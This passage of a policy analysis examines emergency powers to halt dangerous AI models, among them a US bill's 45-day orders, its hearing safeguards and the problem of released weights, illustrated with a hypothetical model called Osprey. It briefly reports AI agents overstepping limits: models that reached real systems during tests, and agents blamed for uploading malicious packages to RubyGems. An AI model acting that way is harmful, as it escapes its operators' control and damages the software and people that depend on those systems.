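Ministers still resisted binding rules in early December. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, warned that Britain might lose access to the best models if it forced developers to accept independent testing, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He said that having "no one to regulate" was as bad as having no regulation. His concern is reasonable for compulsory testing, which would affect every release. It applies less to an emergency power, which would have little effect on developers unless ministers used it. But developers might still hesitate to offer their models in Britain if the wording were vague enough for ministers to use the power often.

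Other proposals are not limited to emergencies. In September Sobel introduced a private member's bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a similar ban and a pause in developing the technology until safety regulations exist. Such laws would take the decision away from individual ministers, but they would give officials no new way to deal with a dangerous model outside the ban.

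### Acting quickly without punishing rivals

The case for emergency powers is that an AI agent can attack many targets in the time it takes to arrange a meeting, so an official who must first persuade a court or legislature may act after the damage is done.

Even a fast emergency power helps only if someone notices the danger. An executive at the software company ThoughtSpot argues in TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* that no shutdown power would have prevented Anthropic's models from reaching real systems during tests, or the upload of more than 2,000 malicious packages to the software library RubyGems in May, an upload that researchers attributed to OpenAI agents. The executive recommends that companies know exactly which passwords and networks each agent can reach, so that they can cut off one agent without stopping everything else.

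This is good advice, and companies should probably try it first. But an order is still needed, because a shutdown power is meant mainly to limit harm already under way, and a company might refuse to act or misjudge the danger. The FRONTIER Act's gradual options would let an official start with the same kind of narrow restriction.

Speed also makes the power easier to abuse. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June and its successor 84 days later, on 1 September. A 45-day order would have lasted for more than half of that period, and customers who had moved to a competitor might not have come back. A secretary who wanted to punish a company for a quarrel with the administration could therefore do serious damage without winning a final hearing.

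The bill makes this harder than it was in June, because the secretary must give reasons to Congress within three days and show the evidence to a developer that asks for a hearing. But the secretary appoints the under secretary, chooses the hearing officer and makes the final decision. An independent hearing officer with the power to end a provisional order would offer much better protection without delaying the initial order.

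### Released weights and dependent users

An order works best against a model that its developer runs on its own computers. If Northmoor had published Osprey's weights, people around the world could have their own copies. The FRONTIER Act would bind Northmoor, its affiliates and anyone who knew of the order and worked with them on the restricted activity, so a cloud company hosting Osprey for Northmoor would have to comply. A criminal who had downloaded the weights and worked alone would probably not be bound, and would be unlikely to obey even if they were.

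The bill extends an order to modified versions and to later models trained largely on the halted one. This would stop Northmoor from adjusting Osprey slightly and releasing it under a new name, but it gives officials no practical way to find a copy on a private computer. To prevent such copies, the secretary would have to issue the order before Northmoor released the weights. Section 8 allows this, since the secretary can act against an "impending" risk and can restrict a release as well as a model already in use. But at that stage most of the evidence would come from tests, and the secretary would have to trust them enough to block a model that had not yet harmed anyone.

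Halting a model also does less good when copies of another are freely available, because criminals can switch to those while the halted model's customers bear the full disruption. The secretary should therefore have to state what attackers could still do after the halt.

Northmoor's customers may include hospitals that use Osprey to read scans or utilities that use it to watch for faults. Section 8 gives them no right to notice or to take part in the developer's hearing. The secretary could exempt them but does not have to consider doing so. An order could also hurt security teams. Smith notes that someone used OpenAI's tools in October to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use. Halting such a tool would slow both attackers and the people repairing the websites, so an order should specify which defenders can keep using it.
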